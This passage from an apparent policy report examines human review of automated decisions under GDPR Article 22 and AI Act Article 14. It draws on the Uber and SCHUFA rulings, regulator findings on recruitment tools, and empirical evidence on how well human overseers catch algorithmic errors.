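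The Italian loan case shows how people can use a privacy notice after something has gone wrong, whether or not they read it beforehand. Deutsche Bank had refused a Poste employee's loan application. She complained that the bank had entered her income and existing debts on a platform that Poste staff could see. As Rijo recounts, she cited the bank's own notice, in which it had promised to pass on only the outcome of its credit check.

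This defence is strongest when the notice is specific. "We may share data with partners" gives a regulator almost nothing to check. Even detailed policies leave room for dispute. When Linden and colleagues compared legal experts' readings of 15 policies, the experts disagreed on about 19% of the compliance checks. Automated analysis makes it easier to look through thousands of notices, but it cannot determine what an ambiguous sentence means.

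It also weakens the case for making one document serve everyone. A regulator needs the full list of recipients, while a loan applicant mainly needs to know who will see the application and how to object. Companies could publish the full record for specialists and a separate short notice for users, both with legal force. A rule would then have to specify which facts the short notice must contain, because a company free to choose could leave out a fact that would make a customer hesitate.

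## Human involvement in automated decisions under the GDPR

Companies must state in their privacy notices whether they make certain decisions about people automatically. Article 22 of the GDPR defines and restricts these decisions. It is the GDPR's closest precedent for the AI Act's oversight duty because it also relies on a person to protect others from a machine's mistakes. Courts and regulators have spent years working out what that person has to do.

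### A restriction that a person can lift

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Companies may make such decisions in only three situations: when a contract with the person requires it, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. If they rely on a contract or consent, they must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. They must also give the person meaningful information about the logic involved.

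The article applies even if nobody invokes it, although it is worded as a "right". *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) notes that 2018 guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities already treated it as a general prohibition. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) confirmed this in 2023.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it does not cover a loan refusal in which a bank employee genuinely takes part. A bank that wants to automate its lending can therefore either rely on one of the three grounds and provide the safeguards, or add a human reviewer. The second option may take only a few seconds of an employee's time per application. It is also a more tempting shortcut than a bad cookie banner, because a reviewer can take the decision outside Article 22, while a bad banner at most helps a company claim that it has met the consent rule.

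### What the person has to do

Lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2022) quote regulators' 2018 guidelines as saying that a decision is not solely automated if a person assesses the process and takes other factors into account in the final decision. The slides add that this involvement must be more than symbolic.

The British regulator, the ICO, summarised its own and the European guidance in 2019. Reviewers must weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation, should not routinely apply it, and need the "authority and competence" to go against it. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), they must also be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. If they routinely agree with it and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated.

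A company can document authority with a job description and competence with a training certificate, but it is much harder to document that somebody thought about a case. The override rate alone doesn't show this. A reviewer who changes two of a system's 100 recommendations may have caught the only two errors or, if there were ten, missed at least eight. This is probably why the ICO asked for evidence of real assessment as well as a count of disagreements.

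Authority and competence may not be enough either. Future of Privacy Forum's *GDPR and the AI Act interplay*, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, draws on cases about Portuguese exam-monitoring software, Dutch gun applicants and Austrian jobseekers. It concludes that the people making the final decisions also need clear instructions or training on when to follow the system's recommendations and when not to.

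The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has produced more detailed guidance. It consulted on a draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), until April 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on tools for meaningful human intervention* lists the draft's four chapters as human factors, technology and design, process, and governance. Under the final version, published on 23 July, assessors must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use (Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*).

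Most of those chapters concern the software and the organisation around the reviewer, so the authority apparently does not expect one conscientious employee to be enough. The draft also cites Article 14 of the AI Act to help explain what human intervention means under the GDPR. A regulator was therefore using the AI Act to interpret the GDPR more than two years before Article 14 was due to bind any company.

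### Britain rewrites the rule

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so the regulators' test is now part of the statute.

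The statute now contains the test but does not explain what "meaningful" means. The ICO published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March, and it was still a draft in August, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). A statutory code will follow, and courts will have to take it into account. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), published in May, noted evidence that organisations were implementing meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

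The British reform gives employers less reason to pretend that a human makes their decisions. An employer that openly automates its rejections no longer faces a general ban, but it must tell candidates about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Using a nominal reviewer still spares the employer these steps, but under the EU's version of the GDPR, the same reviewer may make the whole process lawful.

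### Uber's two reviewers

The most instructive case about human reviewers concerns four drivers whose accounts Uber deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber told the court that its software looked for suspicious patterns, such as a driver repeatedly cancelling rides within a short period. A specialised team then investigated under internal protocols that required it to consider facts beyond the software's output. Two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated an account.

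On paper, this arrangement was fairly elaborate, and it resembles the two-person check that Article 14 of the AI Act requires for biometric identification. The Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's explanation. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber* reports that the court found "meaningful human intervention" and rejected the drivers' claim.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them respond. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* quotes the court's view that the human involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had also not made clear what qualifications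 and knowledge the reviewers had.

Biber mentions two further weaknesses. Uber's own privacy notice said that it used automated decisions to deactivate users identified as fraudulent, and its messages to drivers were too general to identify what the drivers had done. Uber's lawyers were in effect arguing against the company's privacy notice, which is another example of a notice being useful to someone other than its intended reader.

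The remaining driver lost. Uber said it had held a personal interview before the deactivation, the driver did not dispute this, and the court considered it enough to make real human intervention plausible.

The ruling establishes that Uber failed to show that its employees thought before approving the software's findings. This is narrower than a finding that they approved them without thinking, but it is probably more useful to later claimants, who cannot see how a company reviews its decisions internally. It makes sense to look for an interview, since a reviewer who has spoken to the driver has at least had access to information that the software lacked. But a company could respond by merely adding a two-minute call before every deactivation. Reviewers' qualifications and written reasons are good evidence if they reflect a real review, but software can generate reasons as easily as a consent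 string.

Uber said after the ruling that its processes included meaningful human review and that the case concerned only a few drivers, whose accounts it had deactivated between 2018 and 2020.

### Decisions nobody could review

In related judgments the same day, the court also examined decisions made much more often than deactivations. Biber lists ride assignment, price calculation, driver ratings and the "fraud probability scores" on Uber's and Ola's platforms among the processes the court treated as automated decisions. The court reasoned that Uber's pricing system applies to every passenger and that the successive decisions determine what a driver can earn, even though a single fare matters little.

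The companies had to explain how these systems used drivers' data. They objected that this would reveal trade secrets, but the court found the objection disproportionate. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* records a €584,000 penalty against Uber in October 2023 for failing to comply.

WIE International, a foundation representing drivers, has since brought a collective action against Uber over pay and ride allocation. The action covers drivers in seven countries from December 2020 onward. The foundation's summary of the claim in the Dutch courts' 2026 register, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, alleges that Uber makes these decisions without any human involvement and that no exception in Article 22 applies. Consultants hired by the foundation estimate that 48% of the Dutch drivers in their data came to earn less per hour,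 losing €7,508 a year on average. No court has ruled on these allegations.

The case could test how Article 22 applies where adding a human reviewer is impractical. Nobody can consider a driver's circumstances in the moment before the app offers a ride, and even a nominal approval would slow the service. If the court rules that these are automated decisions, Uber will have to rely on one of the exceptions, such as necessity for a contract. The restriction might therefore be harder to avoid for fast systems than for slow ones.

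### When the score is the decision

The CJEU first interpreted Article 22 in a case where one company produced an automated score and a human at another company used it. A German bank refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. The agency described its methods in broad terms but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers, such as the bank, made the decisions.

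If that argument had succeeded, she would have had nobody to ask how the score worked. SCHUFA knew but said it had made no decision, while the bank had made the decision but generally would not know. The CJEU closed this gap on 7 December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The CJEU pointed to the German court's finding that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases". It said a narrower reading would create a risk of circumvention.

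An automated decision under Article 22 requires a decision, solely automated processing and a significant effect. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated score. Nobody disputed that the score was automated, and the Court found the significant effect in how banks used it. The role of the bank's employee is therefore not part of the analysis. Biber quotes the Court's adviser, the Advocate General, who thought that the bank's step could have a "purely formal character".

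This ruling deals with nominal reviewers better than the Uber ruling does, because a court can look at what happened to people with low scores instead of judging how hard a reviewer thought. Before this ruling, courts and authorities had generally not treated predictions and recommendations as fully automated decisions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

But "strongly" is also open-ended. The outcome rested on a factual finding about how banks used the score (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The ruling would presumably apply if banks refused 97% of applicants with a low score, but the court did not specify whether 80% would be enough. The ruling also puts a credit agency in an odd position, because the same score could be a prohibited decision when one bank uses it and only information when another does.

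The ruling had effects well beyond credit. In April 2024 the Dutch state secretary responsible for taxation asked the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, for advice on the automated tools that select tax returns and benefit applications. The authority replied that October in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024).

### Recruiters and the red candidates

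Hiring provides better evidence of everyday practice than the court cases, because a regulator examined employers that nobody had sued. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO spoke to about 30 British employers that used automated recruitment tools (Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*). Most said that the tools only supported their decisions, but the ICO concludes from the evidence in *Meaningful human involvement* that employers were in practice making solely automated decisions.

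Hiring managers at the employers usually saw candidates' scores on a dashboard and chose manually who would go to the next stage. But the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of candidates near the bottom.

In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool marks each candidate green, amber or red and shows the manager their answers. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the green candidates, reads some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though a trained person with full access to the candidates' answers clicked the button.

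This happens because the tool would save the employer very little if managers spent longer on each candidate. Suppose 500 people apply and the tool marks 350 of them red. Reviewing the red candidates would take a manager about 29 minutes at five seconds each, but about 29 hours at five minutes each. The ICO acknowledges that these products exist to reduce human labour, but it still expects meaningful involvement for every candidate unless the employer accepts that it is automating decisions and applies the safeguards.

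The ICO also rejected the argument that people's help in designing and configuring the scoring model counted as human involvement in its decisions. That work happens long before any candidate applies, so it cannot change an individual outcome.

These employers were not a random sample, so the findings cannot show how common the problem is across the economy. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 HR and talent professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. The pattern among the ICO's employers still fits the SCHUFA case. In both, the people who received little or no human attention were those the software had scored badly, who had the most to gain from it. An average across all candidates would hide this, because a manager who reads every green application carefully can appear diligent overall.

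### A person in the decision and a person supervising it

Article 22 applies according to whether a person took part in a decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a system. Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that taking part and overseeing are different roles, and define each by what would happen if the person did nothing.

In the first job, the system cannot act without the person. If a bank cannot send a refusal until an employee approves it, the employee is a "gate", in Baum and Laux's term, even if the approval is mechanical. In the second, the system acts unless the person intervenes. If refusals go out automatically but an employee monitors them and can stop or change one, the employee is a "switch". A system that needs approval and one that allows ten seconds for a veto may look nearly identical on a screen, but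 the employee is a gate in the first and a switch in the second.

On this account, an overseer needs more than the power to change a decision. The person must also be systematically prepared and able to monitor the system consciously and intervene where necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks it creates. Someone who clicks "approve" 400 times a day without reading takes part in the decisions but does not oversee them. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared supervisor under Article 14 of the AI Act may protect people better than the person whom Article 22 of the GDPR appears to require.

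To comply with both the GDPR and the AI Act through human involvement alone, a bank needs somebody to consider each case and somebody to watch the system as a whole. If it lets software refuse loans and has a capable supervisor who intervenes in one case out of 50, it may well satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, but the other 49 refusals probably remain solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. A bank that has an inattentive clerk approve each refusal might claim to be outside Article 22 while providing no useful oversight.

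Baum and Laux accept that one person may have to do both, but they warn that someone who helps to run a process may not be detached enough to criticise it. They suggest having a different person review overall patterns and having the software flag where the operator's judgment departs from an independent benchmark. In the hiring example, the second person could sample red candidates each month and check whether any deserved an interview.

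The AI Act doesn't fit Baum and Laux's distinction neatly. Article 14's two-person check on biometric matches is a gate by their definition because it is mandatory. They say they are not trying to interpret the Act's terms, so this doesn't refute their account, but a company cannot assume that human oversight under the Act always means a supervisor outside the decision.

### Does Article 14 close the loophole?

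Under Article 22 of the GDPR, human involvement takes a decision outside the restriction on automated decisions, but Article 14 of the AI Act has no such exemption. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that under the proposed Act, the high-risk rules would apply even if a human made the final decision on the system's recommendation. Article 6(3) of the final Act exempts some listed systems that do not materially influence decisions, but not those that profile people, as credit scoring and most ranking of job applicants do. An employer therefore cannot avoid Article 14 just because a hiring manager makes the final decision.

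That changes what a company gains from a nominal reviewer, but the reviewer is still nominal. Under the GDPR, the company presents the reviewer's involvement as "meaningful" to avoid a restriction, and under the AI Act it can present the same person's oversight as "effective" to satisfy a duty. It will probably produce the same protocols, training records and logs in both cases.

Uber's reviewers had written instructions, a duty to consider other facts and the power to clear a driver, and two of them had to agree. An inspector using a checklist could find that this meets much of Article 14 of the AI Act. The court rulings do not give the number of drivers the software wrongly flagged, or how many of those the reviewers cleared. Article 14 will demand more than Article 22 of the GDPR has if authorities ask for those numbers. But if authorities accept the protocols alone, companies will lose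 the exemption that human involvement gives them under Article 22 and still be able to comply by adding a reviewer whose role is only symbolic.

Dividing duties between provider and deployer makes the weaker outcome more likely. A recruitment tool could let managers open every candidate's answers, as the one in the ICO's case study did, but the employer could still give them only half an hour to review 350 rejections. As the Future of Privacy Forum observes, the employer could also breach Article 22, because oversight tools alone do not put a decision outside that article's scope.

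Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto raise a more basic objection in *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), arguing that the tasks Article 14 assigns to overseers require almost superhuman abilities. If few people have these abilities, a stricter test of effectiveness would prevent some systems from operating lawfully with the staff that companies are willing to pay for, without turning nominal reviewers into good ones. Regulators might then prefer to relax the test.

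## How well people oversee automated recommendations

Public authorities have used software to sort jobseekers, prisoners and crime victims for more than a decade while leaving the final decision to staff. Their records, along with a number of experiments, offer some evidence on whether overseers can realistically do what Article 14 expects of them. Staff seem to agree with the software nearly all the time. It is much harder to show that they were wrong to agree, or that they approve recommendations unread out of something like consent fatigue, as the history of cookie banners would suggest.

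### Poland's jobseekers

HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) describes a scoring system that Polish job centres used from 2014 to divide unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could apply for. Clerks collected 24 pieces of information, some at registration and the rest in an interview at the computer, and each answer earned between zero and eight points. The interview questions sounded open, but the clerk had to choose each answer from a fixed list, such as the 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work. The system put 2% of people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

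Formally, the system gave advice and the clerk decided, but many clerks treated the computer's answer as final. Others used the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted it to what the unemployed person expected. The rules made it difficult to change a person's category, so formal overrides were presumably rare. But a clerk who wanted a different profile could perhaps get one by choosing different answers in the interview. The log would then record that the clerk had accepted the computer's category, even though the clerk had in effect overruled it.

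The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, blames the clerks' working conditions. It lists excessive workloads, too little training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. *How Context Matters*, a mixed-methods study of the same algorithm, similarly finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shaped what the clerks did. It notes that earlier research had concentrated on people's mental limits. Poland stopped using the system in 2019 after a ruling by its Constitutional Tribunal (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025, *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*).

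### Low override rates in Spain

There are better figures from Spain, where prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate, among other things, how likely an inmate is to reoffend or to break the terms of temporary leave. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, staff interview each inmate every six months and enter their findings on ten items, or on 43 if the inmate is a violent offender or the ten-item version gives a high risk. The software then rates the risk as low, medium or high. About 750 people work with the tool every day, and 100 of them are "validators" who decide whether the result fits the information their colleagues entered.

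A senior official told AlgorithmWatch that the validators' decision matched the software's in at least 95% of cases. The newspaper La Vanguardia, cited in Telos, found that staff had contradicted RisCanvi in 3.2% of 89,638 uses, or about 2,870 times in roughly twelve years.

The Spanish police use another system, VioGén, to estimate the danger to women who report domestic violence. Officers changed about 5% of its scores, according to an external audit cited by Martínez Cristóbal. They can raise a score but not lower it, so the figure excludes cases where an officer thought the score was too high.

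Published figures for how many reoffenders RisCanvi identifies differ widely. In a January 2024 audit, the Catalan Department of Justice records that the full version failed to flag 72% of people who went on to commit another violent offence. AlgorithmWatch cites an earlier report that gives the tool a sensitivity of 77%, meaning that it had labelled 77 of every 100 people who reoffended as medium or high risk. AlgorithmWatch's article wrongly explains this figure as the share of people labelled medium or high risk who reoffended. The audit apparently counts only a high-risk label as a warning, which would explain much of the gap between the two figures. In the earlier data, more than four in five people labelled medium or high risk did not reoffend.

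The software was often wrong and the staff seldom disagreed with it, but a failed prediction is not necessarily a mistake that a colleague could have spotted. If the software gives each of five prisoners a one-in-five chance of reoffending and one of them does, the estimate was right for the group. A validator can catch a missing conviction or a badly completed answer, but can't know who will reoffend. Without a count of the faults validators could have caught, there is no way to tell whether a 3.2% disagreement rate is too low.

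### Two reviewers with the same override rate

How often people override automated recommendations depends on both how well they can tell wrong outputs from right ones and how readily they intervene when in doubt. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate the two.

Suppose a bank's software makes 10,000 yes-or-no loan decisions, 200 of them wrong, and two reviewers each check the whole set. Reviewer A reads the files, overrides 200 decisions and catches 150 of the errors. Reviewer B overrides 200 decisions at random and catches about four errors, because 2% of all the decisions are wrong.

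| | Software alone | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Decisions overridden | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Override rate | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Errors caught | 0 | 150 | about 4 |
| Correct decisions overridden | 0 | 50 | about 196 |
| Errors left at the end | 200 | 100 | about 392 |

Overriding a correct yes-or-no decision makes it wrong, so A halves the number of errors, while B nearly doubles it. Both override 2% of decisions, which is also the software's true error rate, so an inspector who saw only the totals might think both were doing well.

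The theory's usual measure of ability is

d′ = z(share of wrong outputs overridden) − z(share of correct outputs overridden)

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, counted in standard deviations. A overrides 75% of the wrong decisions and 0.5% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 3.2. B overrides 2% of each and scores zero.

Suppose A keeps the same ability but becomes more suspicious, and overrides 2% of the correct decisions instead of 0.5%. On the theory's standard assumptions, A would catch about 177 errors, 27 more than before, but would also wrongly override about 196 correct decisions, 146 more than before. The bank would end up with roughly 219 errors, more than if nobody had checked. That probably isn't worthwhile for loans, though it might be in cancer screening, where a missed tumour is much worse than an unnecessary second scan.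 A regulator that set a minimum override rate would push A towards overriding more decisions, and B could meet the minimum without reading any files.

To find out whether it employs an A or a B, the bank needs outputs it knows are wrong. It could adapt the detection studies that Langer and colleagues proposed, by planting errors in ordinary work and removing them before they reach a customer. If a reviewer caught 38 of 50 errors, the detection rate would be 76%, plus or minus about 12 points. The bank would also have to count the correct outputs that the reviewer changed, because someone who overrides everything would catch all 50 errors.

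### Bias, fatigue and pressure

Staff who approve a wrong output may trust the machine too much, may have stopped paying attention, or may see the mistake and decide it is not worth the trouble of correcting. These causes look the same to an observer but call for different remedies.

The first is automation bias. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions for how to classify them. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, and experienced radiologists were affected too. Much of the cause is probably respect for the machine's apparent expertise. The EDPS notes that people defer most readily when the system does difficult calculations or uses specialised data that they feel unqualified to question. Fatigue is a poor explanation, since a tired reader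 should do worse on every image, whatever the software suggests.

Some deference is reasonable, though. In the loan example, correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 49 to one, so a reviewer who could not recognise errors at all would do best to approve every decision. Calling this a bias would be unfair to the reviewer, but the bank would still be paying for oversight it did not get.

Fatigue would show up as a decline in attention over a shift or a year in the job. The Spanish override rates cannot reveal such a decline because they are totals. The closest case is the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car in the United States in 2018. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, long enough for its operator to stop supervising it, and it alerted the operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. The operator's attention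 seems to have lapsed over time, as fatigue would predict, but one crash cannot show whether the cause was boredom or excessive trust. Watching a road for a rare emergency is also a different job from approving one application after another. Overseers may well develop something like consent fatigue, but nobody has established this from these records.

The evidence of pressure is more concrete. Martínez Cristóbal says officers rarely change VioGén scores partly because police units are overworked, and adds that officers who disagree with the software must write an extra report justifying their decision. Accepting a score requires no such report. The design resembles a cookie banner with "accept" on the first page and "reject" on the second, though the extra step could take half an hour rather than one click. Some officers may well let a doubtful score stand as a result.

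Workload also affects the people who make decisions later in the process. In *Las Juntas de Tratamiento en prisión*, Pedrosa (2025) reports that Catalonia's prison boards, which often use RisCanvi results, made an average of 872 decisions a week on leave and inmates' classification in 2023. Each prison has only one board, and the figure excludes transfers, treatment programmes and much else. Pedrosa doubts that the boards can discuss so many cases properly, but acknowledges that several decisions may concern the same person and that some need less thought than others.

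A third explanation is that officials fear blame. If an official overrides a score and somebody gets hurt, the official may face discipline, a court case or press criticism. If the official follows the score and it turns out to be wrong, Martínez Cristóbal argues, people treat the harm as a flaw in the protocol. The EDPS likewise lists fear of the consequences as a reason not to intervene. If this explanation is right, officials should be much more willing to raise a risk score than to lower it, because a prisoner who stays inside cannot reoffend and expose them to blame. The other two explanations do not predict this difference. VioGén's figures cannot be used to test for it, because its rules forbid officers to lower a score.

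Each cause needs a different remedy. Shorter shifts might reduce fatigue but would do nothing about fear of blame, and a warning about automation bias would not help an officer who already knows the score is wrong. Of these causes, Article 14 names only automation bias.

### Explanations and feedback

The first item on Article 14's list is that overseers should understand what the system can and cannot do. Experiments give some reason to doubt that such understanding improves decisions.

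In *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022) gave 1,263 online participants an estimation task and advice from an algorithm whose quality they could not verify. Explaining how the algorithm worked made participants better at recognising that it was biased, but their own decisions got markedly worse. According to The Parliament Magazine's account of the experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice.

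This result is a problem for anyone who plans to comply with Article 14 by writing better instructions. An overseer could pass a test on the system's weaknesses and still make worse decisions than before reading about them. However, the participants were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task, and an experienced loan officer might make better use of an explanation.

People's decisions did improve when Biermann and colleagues revealed the correct answer after every round. Earlier research on reoffending points the same way. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known study which found that untrained people could outperform COMPAS, an American risk tool. The researchers in that study told participants after each case whether the person had reoffended. In a later study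 without that feedback, people did worse than the algorithm.

Few overseers get such feedback in their jobs. A bank learns whether the borrowers it accepted repaid, but not whether the applicants it refused would have. A prison cannot find out how an inmate would have behaved on a leave it denied. Planted errors would provide some of this feedback, because the employer knows the right answer and can tell the reviewer the same day.

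People can also override a system for bad reasons. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre had human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany oversee recommendations that were either fair or discriminatory. The discriminatory system shifted their decisions toward its own bias. Article 14 relies on overseers to protect applicants from the system, but some overseers of the fair system changed its recommendations to suit their own discriminatory preferences. A company that treated overrides as proof of diligence would have credited these discriminatory changes as well.

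Despite this result, oversight is still useful because a person can stop an unfair recommendation. But an auditor should check whose applications overseers changed and in which direction, since twenty overrides that all move applicants of the same nationality down the list are worse than none.

### People and AI together

The broadest evidence is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of more than a hundred studies. According to the summary in *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), people and AI together performed significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance on decision tasks and improved it on tasks that involve creating something. The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, but brought a gain when the AI was no better.

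That average is discouraging for Article 14, which mostly concerns decisions, and for systems that companies buy because they expect them to outperform staff. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* gives the example of a hospital where an AI tool diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and doctors manage 80%, so it is unclear how the doctors would know which 10% of the tool's answers to change. Because the tool gives nine correct answers for every wrong one, a doctor who catches half of the errors must wrongly change fewer than about 5.6% of the correct answers, or the patients would have been better off with the tool alone.

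Wilson and colleagues go further and suggest that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. This doesn't follow from the figures, because they compare the human-AI combination with whichever partner does better alone. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time, an AI tool 75% and the two together 84%. Suppose a new version of the tool is then right 95% of the time, and doctors using it 90%. The combination used to beat both partners and now does worse than the AI alone, but more patients get a correct diagnosis than before. In-Mind more carefully says that where the AI is better than people, joint decisions may be slightly more accurate than those of people alone but still tend to be less accurate than the AI's.

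The meta-analysis also tests for more than Article 14 requires. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that effective oversight could mean. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection is harder, and synergy, in which person and machine together outperform either alone, is the hardest. The meta-analysis measured synergy. Article 14 requires oversight that prevents or minimises risks, so an overseer who slightly lowers average accuracy but stops the few outputs that would do serious harm could still satisfy it, even though a study that counts every error equally would record that person as a failure.

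### Where staff caught the mistakes

Oversight has worked in some cases. The Parliament Magazine reports that operators of self-driving cars have taken over in time to avoid danger and that child welfare staff have corrected erroneous algorithmic advice. In-Mind cites *A case for humans-in-the-loop*, a 2020 study of decisions made with erroneous algorithmic scores, as a promising example. The Parliament Magazine also mentions the millions of people who easily spotted false statements by early versions of ChatGPT. That example is less relevant now because, according to In-Mind, people find it harder to tell accurate outputs from inaccurate ones as systems advance.

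In the successful cases, the overseer could usually check the output against other information. The driver could see the road, and a child welfare worker may know things about a family that were not used to calculate the score. A RisCanvi validator who sees only what a colleague typed into the form has much less to check the output against.

Expertise also seems to matter. Portela and colleagues asked people to predict whether released prisoners would return to prison, then showed them a prediction from a machine-learning version of RisCanvi and let them revise their answer. Every group became more accurate with the software's help. Criminology and data science students and professionals, some of whom used RisCanvi at work, did significantly better than people recruited online. In discussions afterwards, the professionals rejected full automation but found the tool valuable for training,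 consistency and double-checking difficult cases.

It is sensible to have people commit to an answer before they see the software's, because they then have something to compare it with. But the participants moved towards the software's predictions, so the experiment is good evidence that software can correct people and provides much less evidence about whether people can correct it. Mistakes in the experiment also had no consequences for a real prisoner or for the participant's career.

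According to Gaube and colleagues, error detection depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer has the skill to find them, and whether the available interventions work. A weakness in one limits the value of the others. If half of a system's errors are visible on the screen, the overseer notices 80% of those, and 90% of corrections take effect, oversight removes 36% of the errors. Training the overseer to notice every visible error would raise this to 45%. Making all the errors visible instead would raise it to 72%, if the overseer still noticed 80% of them.

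Reviewers cannot detect some errors from a single case. For example, they can learn almost nothing from one rejected applicant about whether a system disadvantages women, because the pattern appears only across hundreds of decisions. Gaube and colleagues therefore propose several layers of oversight. In their hospital example, a radiologist checks the AI's reading of a head scan, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses, and a safety officer monitors whether the system's performance drifts over time. Each person needs different information, and the hospital has to set aside working hours for all three.

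Walter (2023) argues in *Human Oversight Done Right* that every high-risk use should be tested to see whether human oversight can prevent harm, and that overseers should receive feedback on their past decisions. The Parliament Magazine's stricter proposal would require randomised trials as part of conformity assessment and keep a system off the market in its current form if overseers could not prevent its biases.

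Companies have little commercial reason to run such trials voluntarily. In-Mind reports strong evidence that people accept an AI system more readily when a human is involved, and says that even a purely symbolic role can make automated decisions feel more familiar. A trial could only take away that advantage in acceptance. In a trial, the provider would also struggle to reproduce the workload a bank will give its staff.

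## Usability testing of medical devices as a rival precedent

Manufacturers of medical devices test their products on intended users because regulators expect to see the results. Their experience may be a better guide to how Article 14 will be met than experience with the GDPR, since the AI Act takes its structure from EU product-safety law. Both the AI Act and product-safety law require a company to show that a product meets general requirements before selling it, whereas companies could put cookie banners online without first showing a regulator anything. Both also let companies use harmonised standards to show that they meet the requirements.

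### A duty to reduce use errors

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation took effect in May 2021. Its first annex requires manufacturers to reduce "as far as possible" the risks of use error caused by a device's ergonomic features and the place where it is used. They must also consider the intended users' knowledge, experience, training and, where relevant, medical condition. "As far as possible" is no more precise than "effectively" in Article 14. The regulation doesn't impose a particular usability standard, as the certification company TÜV NORD explains, but manufacturers must still show that the design is safe.

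Many manufacturers follow the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Medical devices* (2015), a standard known as IEC 62366-1. It defines a use error as something a user does, or fails to do, that leads to a different result from the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. The definition does not depend on fault, so if a nurse misses a warning because the text is too small, that is a use error and the manufacturer has to deal with it.

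The standard sets out a process and leaves the design to the manufacturer. The manufacturer describes who will use the device and where, then lists the errors these users could make and the sequences of actions that could end in harm. While designing the interface, it runs small tests and fixes the problems they reveal. A final test must provide objective evidence that people can use the finished interface safely.

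The standard also ranks the remedies. A manufacturer should make the design itself safe if it can, add protective measures if it can't, and rely on warnings and instructions last. A manufacturer that relies on a warning has to show that the intended users can notice and understand it, and that it helps them use the device correctly. A company that applied this approach to Article 14 would need evidence that a training slide worked before relying on it alone to deal with automation bias.

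Assessors check compliance by inspecting the manufacturer's usability file, so this process can also turn into paperwork. Under the standard, a device whose manufacturer has followed the process is presumed acceptably safe to use unless objective evidence, such as hospital reports, indicates otherwise.

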